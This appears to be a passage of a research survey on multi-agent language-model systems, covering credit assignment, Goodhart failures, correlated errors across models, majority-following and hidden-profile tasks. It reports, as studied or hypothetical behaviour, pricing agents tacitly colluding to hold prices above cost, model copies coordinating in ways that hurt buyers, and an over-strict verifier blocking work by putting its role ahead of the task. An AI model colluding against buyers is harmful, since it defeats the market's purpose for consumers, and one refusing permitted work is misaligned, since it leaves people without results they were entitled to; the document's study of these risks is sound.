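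In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language-model agents in which a Thinker wrote out reasoning and a Solver gave the final answer to a mathematics problem. They credited the Thinker with the pair's result minus the result of the Solver working alone. The Solver could not be credited this way, because without it there is no answer. On the main test set, this method beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models they compared. On a smaller set of competition problems, one model rose from 25% to 35%, while another fell from 57.5% to 45%. These are single runs, and the method used extra calls to the program that checks answers, so small differences mean little.

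The subtraction may also measure the wrong thing. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each cover one region and another agent combines their work into a report. Removing one agent's text gives the combining agent a kind of incomplete input it did not encounter in training. The difference then reflects both the value of the missing text and how well the combining agent handles the incomplete input.

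Even a perfect difference reward only makes each agent better at raising G. If G is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, assigning credit more accurately makes the group better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Goodhart's law with several optimisers

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of a program that was told to sort a list and returned an empty one, which is in a sense sorted. The paper extends the law to several agents that optimise at once, where a proxy that is sound for each agent alone can fail when the others act on theirs. It describes five ways this can happen. In three, an opponent exploits a victim by steering its choices, feeding it false or filtered evidence, or tampering with its reward.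 The other two, accidental steering and coordination failure, require no ill will.

One of his models of accidental steering uses a threshold. Each agent's metric is its own setting, xᵢ. The group's result is a constant plus the sum of the settings if that sum is at most T, and the constant minus the sum if it is greater than T. For example, the constant could be 20 and T could be 10, with four agents that each start at a setting of 2.

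| Agents that go from 2 to 3 | Sum of settings | Group's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 28 |
| 1 | 9 | 29 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |

A tester who tried the change on any one agent would correctly approve it, because each agent's metric rises from 2 to 3 in every case, including those in which the result collapses. No agent can see the other settings. Manheim stresses that this can happen to agents that are collaborating. He gives overfishing across several regions as a real example, where each fleet sees only its local stock, and adds that actual fleets are usually selfish as well, which makes the problem worse.

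Agents can waste effort through poor coordination even when they all have the same goals. In Manheim's model of resource contention, agents bid for parts of a fixed resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Suppose four agents each have a budget of 10. If they all bid 5 instead of 1, each still gets a quarter of the resource but has 5 left to put it to use, rather than 9. Manheim gives the example of scientists who apply for grants with resources they could have used for research.

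### The commons

In the fishing case, selfishness alone is enough to cause overfishing, even if every agent has full information. Let H be the total amount of fishing, and let each unit of fishing yield 1 − H, so that crowding lowers the yield. The total catch, H(1 − H), is largest at H = 0.5, where it is 0.25. An agent that fishes a little more gains the current yield on the extra fishing and bears the drop in yield only on its own fishing, while the other agents bear the rest. With four agents, none can gain by changing its own amount when each fishes 0.2, so H is 0.8 and the catch is 0.16. This is over a third below the maximum, although each agent has correctly maximised its own catch given what the others do. The loss grows as more agents join.

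The same arithmetic applies to any resource that agents share, such as a server or the attention of the one person who approves their requests. In principle, a difference reward would prevent overuse. It gives each agent the group's catch with that agent minus the catch without it, which accounts for the fish that the others lose, so each agent would stop when H reached 0.5. Without such a reward, the users of the resource need an agreement. Citing Ostrom's work on public goods, Manheim writes that this requires somebody to anticipate or notice the conflict and a reliable mechanism for settling it.

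### When sellers can hold a high price

If a market's purpose is to serve buyers at competitive prices, cooperation among sellers defeats that purpose. Suppose n equal sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. If the sellers compete only once, each gains by undercutting the others until the price falls to cost. If they compete repeatedly, the threat of a price war can keep the price above cost, even without an agreement.

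Let the sellers together earn 1 per period at the high price. The discount factor, δ, is what a unit of profit in the next period is worth now. A seller that keeps to the high price earns 1/n in every period, which is worth

(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller that shaves its price takes the whole market once, for a profit of 1. The others then drop to cost for good, and it earns nothing more. Keeping the price high is at least as good when 1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which rearranges to

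δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain the high price, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 1/2, three need at least 2/3, and eight need at least 7/8. The threshold rises because, with more sellers, each earns a smaller share of the profit at the high price and has more to gain by undercutting it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the relevant factors.

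The condition offers less protection than it seems to when software sets the prices. At an interest rate of 5% a year, sellers who revise their prices annually have a discount factor δ of 0.952, which supports at most 21 of them. Sellers who revise daily, and spot a price cut by the next day, have a δ close enough to 1 for about 7,500 of them to satisfy the inequality. The risk that the market will close lowers the limit. A 10% chance of closing each period caps δ at 0.9 and the number of sellers at ten. If everyone knows which period is the last, sellers will undercut the high price in that period because they have no later profit to protect, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier period.

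Sellers who meet the condition will not necessarily collude. The competitive price is also an equilibrium for patient sellers, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium they will reach. A price far above cost is also not always a sign of collusion. Manheim recalls two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars, which benefited neither seller.

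### Two agents that revise one another's work

In most of these models, agents choose actions and then collect a payoff. Agents that write together do something else: each takes the other's latest draft and changes it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, model this with two agents, W and U, that take turns moving one list of numbers towards different targets, w\* and u\*:

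w(t+1) = u(t) − η S_W (u(t) − w\*)

u(t+1) = w(t+1) − η S_U (w(t+1) − u\*)

The step size η is small. The matrices S_W and S_U come from the examples in each agent's prompt and determine how strongly the agent pulls in each direction.

When the agents are adjusting a single number, the outcome is a weighted average of their targets. Suppose W wants a report of 200 words and U wants one of 1,000. If they pull equally hard, the length settles near 600. If W pulls three times as hard, it settles near 400, which is 200 words from W's target and 600 from U's. Neither agent reaches its target, however many rounds they run. In general, as the steps become very small, U's remaining error is (S_W + S_U)⁻¹S_W applied to the gap between the targets, and W's is (S_W + S_U)⁻¹S_U applied to the same gap. Each agent therefore loses most in the directions where the other pulls harder.

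With several numbers, each target is an arrow, and the angle between the arrows measures how far the objectives diverge. If both arrows have length 1 and the agents pull equally in every direction, each agent's error is the sine of half the angle. It is 0 when the objectives coincide, 0.5 at 60 degrees, 0.71 at 90 and 1 when they are opposite. Cosentino and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on the error that never fall as the angle grows, and the errors in their 1,000 simulated interactions grew with the angle. Within those bounds, the error itself can still fall. For example, if W pulls almost only along one axis and U almost only along the other, U's error can be smaller for opposite targets than for targets at right angles.

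Part of this is unsurprising, since one document cannot match two targets. The model adds a way to calculate, before the agents start, where the document will end up. It measures error against each agent's own target, not against what the designer wanted, so a designer who asks one agent for brevity and another for completeness may be quite happy with 600 words. Under the same equations, if U may choose a new target at every turn, it can help W reach W's goal faster than W would alone.

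The agents in this model are simplified stand-ins for language models, chosen because they are easier to analyze. Each is a single-layer network with a linear form of attention (the mechanism that relates parts of the input). Cosentino and colleagues trained it to imitate gradient descent, a method of reducing error in small steps, on linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. The objectives stay fixed, and the two prompts together must cover every direction. The paper also reports runs with GPT-5-mini, a commercial model, but these use the same regression tasks and a prompt that contains the formula for the step, so they test whether the model can carry out the calculation. They do not show that two agents editing an essay behave this way, and Cosentino and colleagues say that their results do not directly explain collaboration on open-ended writing, reasoning or code.

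### Do agents trained on text have payoffs?

All of this theory assumes that agents maximise something. A language model learned to predict text, and further training shaped it in ways its developer may not fully understand, so nobody can look up its discount factor.

One reason to use the theory anyway is that training can favour a high score in an agent's role even if the agent wants nothing. Markets can have a similar effect when firms keep the pricing agents that earn most and drop the others. Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure makes no assumption about the type of agent. Reid and colleagues use words such as "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent, and the economic models can be read the same way. The over-strict verifier that Shen and colleagues describe put its role ahead of the task, much as a worker with a badly chosen bonus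 would.

However, a derivation such as δ ≥ 1 − 1/n assumes stable preferences. Reid and colleagues report that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording and lose track of the task over long contexts, so the same seller might be patient under one prompt and impatient under another. Models are also trained on many texts about teamwork, fairness and price wars, and may imitate what people in such texts would do. The reasoning can also be circular. If an analyst concludes that an agent's effort must have been costly because the agent did little work, the theory hasn't explained why it did so little.

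Copies of one model raise a more specific objection. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs, but copies that receive similar prompts will tend to change together. If the four agents in Holmstrom's team always choose the same effort, each earns e − e²/2 and the best choice is 1, so no agent free-rides. A developer who trains one set of shared weights on the team's total reward gets the same result. Similarly, sellers that run on one model might keep prices high without the threat of a price war. The overlap that makes a vote unreliable could thus improve teamwork and harm buyers, and standard theory would predict neither effect because it treats each agent's choice as separate.

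The theory seems most reliable for agents that rewards have shaped, and least reliable for agents that have only been given a role in a prompt. Even for prompted agents, it suggests which changes should affect behaviour: how many agents share a reward, whether anyone can see individual contributions, and whether the agents know when the last round is. The figures of 0.25 and 7/8 are not forecasts for these agents. But if a group's behaviour does not respond to any of those changes, its failure probably has another cause, such as the wording of the prompt.

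## Measurements of how often agents make the same mistakes

Theory does not establish how much the errors of real agents overlap, so researchers measure it by giving many agents the same task and comparing the results. The simplest case is copies of the same agent working without contact, because any similarity the task does not require must come from the model or prompt they share.

### Copies without contact

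Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of agents making the same choices. In an early version of an experiment on building a game, 30 agents on the same model all started at once. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in a shared store of code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that left the subject open, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another swarm, each agent had to create something impressive. Over half of them built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which translates programs, including its own code. These agents could message one another, so copying may have played a part. Those with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

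None of these choices is an error, but a shared choice does harm when it is bad or when it causes the agents to get in one another's way. Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance" and infers that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others probably will too. Its evidence is a list of examples, without rates across experiments or a human comparison group. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude models.

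In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of models' answers more systematically. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, such as one for a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, so that two answers with identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise iPhone cases.

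These numbers alone make it hard to tell whether 0.8 is high. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer that range only as a guide to the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers told ideas apart. In the original data, 61% of pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but pairs above 0.8 were still two to three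 times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the measurement within 15 newer models and got an average of 0.805, close to the original result. Of their 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a matching set of human answers. Schaeffer's team tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

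Chen compared errors more directly by repeatedly asking one strong model the same difficult multiple-choice questions. The correlation between the errors of its separate attempts was 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula for effective votes, any number of copies of the one model would provide at most 1.25 independent votes' worth of information, while a large group of different models with the lower correlation could provide up to 2.4.

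### Different models, the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models using existing answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions. The other leaderboard, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

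On HELM, when both models in a pair answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Every pair on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

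When two models both answer a question wrong, this measure gives how often they choose the same wrong option. Unlike the correlation ρ, it doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong, so it can be 100% even for two models that rarely fail on the same question. The measure is useful because wrong votes do the most damage when they match. Five agents that give the same wrong answer look like a reliable majority, while the dispute would be obvious if each gave a different one.

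Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much several characteristics of a pair of models contribute to their agreement. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies had a predicted agreement of 0.60. Coming from the same company added only 0.02, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 0.14, raising the prediction to about 0.74. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, a shared company added 0.07, a shared architecture added 0.08, and the same increase in accuracy added 0.05. Choosing models from different companies therefore removes some of the overlap, but much of it can return if they are each company's best models.

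Some overlaps have no visible explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Using these two models together for diversity would have added almost none.

Agreement on wrong answers doesn't prove that two models share a defect. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and Kim and colleagues point out that accurate models may prefer the ones that are nearly right. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, since the best models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. The models tested are also old by now, and even those the paper counts as the latest in its hiring experiment date from 2024.

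### Questions that every model gets wrong

In June 2026, Chen tested 67 newer models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He measured their all-wrong rate, β, by counting the questions that every model got wrong.

| Task | Models | Questions | Wrong for every model | β (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
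| MATH-Hard, its hardest level | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to 3%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

If errors were independent, 67 models would almost never all fail on the same question. On MATH-500, they all failed on 17 of 330 questions. The intervals in the table are wide because there were few such failures, so the table does not establish that they are more common in programming than in mathematics.

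The two science rows use questions from the same set, but Chen removed the answer options for one of them, and joint failures appeared where there had been none. One reason is that an agent guessing at random on a four-option question has a one in four chance of being right. The probability that 52 such guesses all miss is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million. A β near zero on multiple-choice questions can therefore result from lucky guesses. Agents writing software or reports rarely choose from a list of answers, so the free-response result is probably the better guide to most of the work they do.

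The size of the change is uncertain, however. The free-response test used 18 models instead of 52, and a smaller group is less likely to include one that is right. Five language models decided by majority vote whether each answer matched the reference answer. β would have been 3.8% if one approval had been enough and 24.1% if all five had been required. The test also lost many of the hardest questions because some models gave incomplete answers, so Chen thinks the true rate is higher.

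Pairwise correlations would not have revealed this pattern. Programming and multiple-choice science had almost the same average correlation between models' errors, 0.27 and 0.25, but only programming had questions that every model got wrong. On MATH-500, Chen fitted a Gaussian copula, the smooth model of shared error, to the average pairwise correlation. The observed β was about 2.5 times the 2.1% this model predicted (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Using each pair's correlation across the 67 models raised the prediction only to 2.3%. There was no gap for pairs of models, but it widened as he added more, as his theory had predicted.

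A copula calculation requires the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to fail, which statisticians estimate from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The ordinary correlation between those answers, coded as zeros and ones, is lower. Chen reports that an earlier version of his analysis used the ordinary correlation by mistake, which produced nearly all of the 32-fold gap it found.

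Grading errors can also inflate these figures, because a grader that doesn't recognise a correct answer in an unusual form can fail every good model at once. If five of the 17 shared failures on MATH-500 were grading errors, β would fall from 5.2% to 3.6%. On his project page, *CO · FAILURE*, Chen now writes that "once the grading is right", blind spots common to all of today's leading models are rare. This conclusion is milder than the one in his June paper, and it suggests that the percentages above may be high estimates. The paper also left out versions of models that specialise in long reasoning, which might solve some of the problems that all the tested models failed.

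### A judge with the same blind spots

Shared errors can mislead a model that judges other models, even when the agents don't vote. Kim and colleagues used the answers of the most accurate model from each of several companies as a key to grade all the other models. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

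For example, suppose a judge and another model answer the same 100 four-option questions, and the judge accepts only answers that match its own. The judge gets 20 wrong and the other model gets 30 wrong, including 15 that both get wrong, so both are right on 65. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the 15, the judge accepts nine wrong answers. It also rejects the five correct answers to questions that it alone got wrong, so it gives the other model a score of 74 instead of its true score of 70. If they chose the same wrong option only a third of the time, as expected by chance, the judge would accept five wrong answers and the score would be 70, so all of the inflation comes from agreement beyond chance.

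The judge underrates a stronger model because it cannot recognise correct answers that it would not have given itself. However, the judge in the experiment has only its own answer to rely on. A reviewer that runs the code or checks a calculation has other evidence and may do better.

### Twenty employers and one shortlist

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by having 20 models rate how well 60 real résumés fitted 30 real job descriptions. In the simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had independently rejected each applicant with a 75% probability, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have been rejected by all of them. If every firm had used the same model, the rate would have been 75%.

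Independent decisions are an odd ideal here, because twenty employers with perfect judgement would also choose the same quarter of the applicants for the same job and reject the rest. When every employer rejects many of the same applicants, this shows that their models agree, but not that the models are wrong.

To look for shared errors, the researchers rated 450 of the combinations themselves and subtracted their ratings from the models'. For two models of typical accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may account for part of this, because if a person rates a good candidate too low, every model that rates the candidate correctly will appear too generous. The correlation is therefore evidence that the models differ from the researchers' ratings in similar ways, which is weaker than evidence that they make the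 same mistakes.

The effects also change when firms compete for staff. In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they ranked higher, because the few favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. Of the markets where firms used language models, this one was the worst for firms, because they were less likely to hire the best candidates. Firms did best with the latest models, which shared more errors than a random selection of models but were individually more accurate, so reducing overlap by using worse models is not always worthwhile.

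### Three models settling a market

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured shared errors in settling prediction markets, a job that companies might give to a group of agents. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so somebody has to decide afterwards whether it did. Kota gave 1,189 settled yes-or-no questions from the exchange Kalshi to GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. For each question, all three models received the same sources, up to ten from a search engine.

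The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. The best voting rule, which gave more weight to confident answers, was right 83.43% of the time, compared with 82.42% for the best single model, a gain of about 12 questions. If all three models had been as accurate as the best one and their errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right almost 92% of the time, though this overstates what was possible because the other two models were weaker.

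All three models, each from a different company, confidently agreed on 47% of the questions, and 97.87% of those answers were correct. Agreement is therefore a useful signal, but all three models were confidently wrong on the other 2% of these questions, about a dozen in total. A system that asks for human help only when its agents disagree would have missed these errors.

Every model read the same sources, so the experiment cannot distinguish errors caused by the models from errors caused by the documents. Kota deliberately gave the models the same evidence to compare how well they reason from it. Many real groups also share a search tool, so the figure that combines both kinds of error may be more relevant to them.

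### How much is just difficulty?

Models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) argues that difficulty accounts for most of the overlap in errors, based on results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. He first compared how often two models failed together with how often they would by chance, given each one's overall error rate. On this measure, where zero means no more than chance, the median across pairs was 0.498. After he adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was −0.018.

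The adjustment comes from educational testing, where it goes by the name of the two-parameter logistic model. It predicts the chance that a model with ability θ answers a given question correctly as

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, its chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a = 1, the chance is 88% for a model two units above the difficulty and 12% for a model two units below. The analyst estimates ability, a and b from the data, subtracts each prediction from the actual result, and checks whether the models' remainders are still correlated. The remainders are small when two models both fail a question that almost every model fails, and large when they both fail one that models of their ability usually get right.

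In Zinner's data, an average pair of models shares little beyond the general tendency to fail on hard questions. This is a serious objection to treating raw overlap in errors as proof of a hidden defect. He found that models that fail together hardly group by developer, though he cautions that this does not make the developer irrelevant.

The result is still tentative. It comes from a self-published briefing that names "Beacon Bot" as a co-author. Only 3,253 of 77,815 possible pairs of models, about 4%, shared enough questions to be included. Outsiders also cannot repeat every analysis from the raw results using the published files.

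The adjustment can reveal two models that are unusually alike, but it can't distinguish a flaw that all models share from a question that is hard for any reasoner, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own results. If every model in the bakery's market subtracted one clock time from another without allowing for the clock change, questions about that night would count as hard, and b would include the effect of the shared flaw. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, also makes the remainders for each question add up to zero across the models, so the average correlation between models' remainders must be near zero or slightly below. Comparing how hard questions are for models and for people might help, since a question that people find easy but every model fails would suggest a flaw the models share.

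A newer test by Zinner avoids the patchy coverage by giving ten models the same 1,500 fresh questions. After adjustment, a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) remained between models from different families, which is much less than the raw overlap but probably not zero.

Whether agents fail together because a question is hard or because they share a flaw makes little difference to a majority vote, which fails whenever most of them are wrong. But the cause does affect what to try next. Suppose each of 11 agents has an 80% chance of getting a hard question wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong 99% of the time, but at least one agent is right 91% of the time, so a good way of checking answers could find the right one in many cases where the vote fails. If a shared flaw made all 11 fail together, checking wouldn't help because none of their answers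 would be correct.

### What these tests leave out

Benchmarks are a convenient source of evidence because leaderboards already store many models' answers to the same questions. But benchmarks need questions with known answers, so they tend to use examinations, contest problems and past events. Much of the work that people give to agents, such as designing a program or planning a purchase, has no answer key. When researchers make a key from their own opinions, as in the hiring study, errors in the key are hard to separate from errors that the models share.

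Joint failures are also too rare for tests of this size to measure well. Estimating a β of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 questions, but Chen's largest test in the table has 330. A single new model that solves some of the remaining problems would also lower β.

Most of these measurements also give each model a clean question and record one answer. A working agent takes many steps, and two copies that begin alike may behave differently as they read different files. Shared inputs can instead make failures coincide more often. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became 4.3 times as common, with an interval of 3.4 to 5.9. He treats this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such conflicts occur in use, but it suggests that models whose errors overlap little on an ordinary test may still fail together when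 they all receive the same bad prompt.

The main figures here also come from models that answered separately, so they don't account for agents copying each other's errors or correcting their own after seeing a better answer.

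## Experiments on agents that see one another's answers

When agents see one another's answers, they may copy a mistake or correct one. To find out which, experimenters keep the model and the question fixed and change what each agent sees. The simplest experiments use a question with no content, so an agent can base its answer only on its peers' choices.

### Fifty agents and two meaningless letters

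*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) reports such an experiment on ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Half of the agents start with the letter k and half with z. A program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the others with the letter each one supports, and asks which letter it wants to support. The agent has no memory of earlier turns and does not see its own current letter. Its reply replaces that letter, and the program picks another agent. The prompt calls the others "friends" but contains no instruction to agree with them. The researchers used letters because models favour some words over others, such as "yes" over "no", and they swapped the two letters at random to cancel any remaining preference.

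In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, within about ten turns per agent, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

One equation describes nearly all the models. Let m be the lead of k, meaning the share of agents that support k minus the share that support z. The chance that the next agent picks k is about

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(F · m)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. F is the majority force, which the paper writes as β. If F is 0, every agent in effect tosses a coin. If 60% of the group supports k, m is 0.2, and the next agent picks k with a probability of 60% at F = 1 and 77% at F = 3. Near an even split, an agent with F = 1 picks each letter about as often as the group supports it, so a small lead neither grows nor shrinks. Small leads grow if F is above 1 and fade if it is below.

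The same equation appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with the average of the others. A low F corresponds to a high temperature, which makes the atoms more erratic. The lead m settles where m = tanh(F · m). At F = 2, the lead is 0.96, so 98% of the agents are on one side.

A group needs a stronger pull to become unanimous. Once it is unanimous, the next agent picks the other letter with a probability of about exp(−2F). With N agents, this averages one dissenter per round when F = ½ ln N, the same threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. Above this threshold, a group becomes unanimous quickly, while below it the expected wait grows exponentially with group size.

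The threshold rises with group size, from 1.7 for 30 agents to 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the measured force falls as the group grows, although longer lists do not make the models much worse at simple counting. Unanimity therefore breaks down where the force meets the threshold, at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's force was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. When the researchers started with 150 Llama agents and separated those that disagreed, the group kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to stay in agreement.

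A group can lose unanimity and still keep a majority. A group of 1,000 agents with a force of 2 would almost never agree completely, but about 979 of them would support the same letter. For a designer worried about copying, that is nearly as bad as all 1,000 agreeing.

ScienceAlert, a science news site, reports that the study has since appeared in *Science Advances*, and quotes De Marzo as saying that every model obeys the same law. In the preprint, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and went slightly against small majorities. The measured times for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents come from a single run. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024. The more capable ones generally had a stronger majority force, but that trend may not continue in today's models.

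The task also had no right answer, so following the majority was never a mistake. The experiment shows that many models follow a majority without being told to, but it does not measure how much contrary evidence they would disregard to do so.

### When the group prefers what its members do not

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents meet in random pairs, and each names one of two words. The words carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his" or "straight" and "gay". Both agents gain points if their words match and lose a smaller number if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings and never sees the whole group.

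The groups usually settled on one word, but not always the one that members preferred at the start. Some groups strengthened their members' initial preference, a few reversed it, and others developed a strong preference even though their members started neutral. Agents on Llama 3.1, for example, favoured "straight" at first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Agents on all four models had nearly the same starting preference between "her" and "his", but groups of 24 settled on "her" with two models and on "his" with the other two.

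A reversal is possible because the opening preference describes an agent with an empty memory, which is only one of the 1,365 possible memories in this game. After a few meetings, the agent responds to a history of matches and mismatches, and its preference given that history may be the opposite.

Larger groups made the outcome more predictable. For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was 60% with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically 100% with 1,000. As in Condorcet's theorem, a slight bias in individual responses makes one outcome nearly certain when the group is large. Chance early in the run can lead a small group to settle on either word, but its effect averages out as the group grows. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

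Group size had opposite effects in the two experiments. De Marzo's agents saw everyone's answers, and large groups of most models failed to agree. In Flint's experiment, where agents saw one partner's answer at a time, large groups nearly always agreed, each time on the same word. A developer who tests three agents therefore cannot infer how 100 will behave, or even whether they will agree more or less often, without knowing what each agent sees.

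To simulate thousands of agents, Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probabilities for every possible memory once, then drew each agent's choices from them. They checked this shortcut against live models and found close agreement. However, they asked the model to predict what a "Player 1" would do, which may differ from what the model would do itself. They also use "misalignment" to mean a gap between the group's choice and its members' preferences, not a conflict with human values.

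### Facts that only one agent holds

When a task has a right answer, an experiment can test whether communication helps agents find it. Suppose the bakery asks four agents to choose between two flour suppliers. All four know the same three points in favour of supplier A, and each knows a different point in favour of supplier B. If every point matters equally, each agent counts three against one and prefers A, but the group as a whole knows three points for A and four for B. Without discussion, the agents would vote unanimously for the wrong supplier, even if they reasoned perfectly and ran on four different models. To find the right answer in a hidden-profile task like this one, agents have to share what they know.

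Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, which discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single coin toss for the whole group would pick the better option 50% of the time, while four agents voting at random would give it a majority 31% of the time, because a tie is not a majority. With most models, then, groups chose the better option about as often after discussion as they would have by guessing.

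The groups failed because the agents never pooled their facts, or pooled them too late to change the vote. The models could judge the evidence, since a single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. According to Anthropic, members of human groups either fail to volunteer what only they know or stop pressing it once the others seem to agree. Anthropic's scores do not show which of these explains the agents' failures. Recording whether each private fact appears in the discussion would help, because agents that stay silent need a different fix from agents that speak and are ignored.

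### An informant that lies

In Anthropic's other test, an agent does worse if it believes too much of what it is told. This agent, the listener, makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of two routes is faster. It relies on reports from four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener. The scouts' reports partly overlap, so a lie sooner or later contradicts what honest scouts report.

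Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that averages all the reports and one that drops a scout as soon as two others contradict it. Newer models came closer to the best possible score. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%. The scouts follow a script, so the experiment tests one agent's judgement. It doesn't test what happens when the listener's conclusions influence what the others report.

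In the scout test, agents should often discount a claim that only one peer makes, but in the hidden-profile task that peer has the decisive fact. Telling agents to distrust such claims would protect them from the liar but make them worse at choosing the supplier, and telling them to take the claims seriously would have the reverse effect. Anthropic concludes that no single setting for trust can fix both problems.

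The liar's report conflicts with other reports about the same thing, while a private fact adds something the others have no information about. An agent could use this difference by distrusting sources that others contradict and still asking for details when a peer reports something new. This would fail against a liar who invents facts that nobody else can check. People handle that case with institutions as well as judgement. Anthropic points out that courts give less weight to witnesses with an interest in the outcome but still protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that the conflict comes from blunt instructions, and that a better model can be both more sceptical and more receptive.

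### Correct minorities in medical panels

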